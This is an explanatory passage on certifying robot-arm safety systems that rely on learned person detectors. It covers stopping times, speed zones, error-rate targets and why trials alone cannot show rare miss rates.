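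The learned detector can stay outside the safety function only if the certified sensor can stop the arm from full speed. A worker two metres away who walks at 1.6 metres per second reaches the arm in 1.25 seconds, so the camera, computer and brakes must stop it within that time. If the arm needs two seconds to stop from full speed but only one second once it has slowed down, the early slowdown is essential, and a worker missed in the outer zone is in danger. The learned detector is then part of the safety function, even though its software has not changed. Anyone who approves a system with three speed zones, such as PROTECT, should check this for each zone.

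The same happens when the detector is allowed to cancel a stop. If the conventional sensor stops the arm for every object except those the detector labels as carts, the dangerous errors are labelling a worker as a cart and overlooking a worker beside one. With 20 such encounters an hour, the limit of one error in 20 million applies to this decision. Companies can avoid relying on the detector for this decision by having the carts report their positions to the controller, which then does not need a camera to recognise them.

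If the arm moves too slowly and with too little force to injure anyone, a worker the detector misses is not in danger. But slowing the arm reduces production, which is why companies want better detectors.

Manufacturers can also combine several kinds of evidence, using covering test sets and searches for failing slices to find faults, and then a random trial to show a moderate miss rate. At 20 encounters an hour, a detector that misses one person in 10,000 misses someone every 500 hours. Keeping dangerous failures to at most one in a million hours then requires a second safeguard that fails in at most one in 2,000 of these missed encounters.

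To show this by trials alone, engineers would need about 6,000 missed encounters in which the safeguard worked every time. At one missed encounter every 500 hours, that would again take three million hours. Staged scenes supply missed encounters faster, but only from causes that the engineers already know. The claim is easier to support with a laser scanner or a time-of-flight camera, because engineers can use the physics of the device as evidence and do not have to predict which people the neural network will miss.
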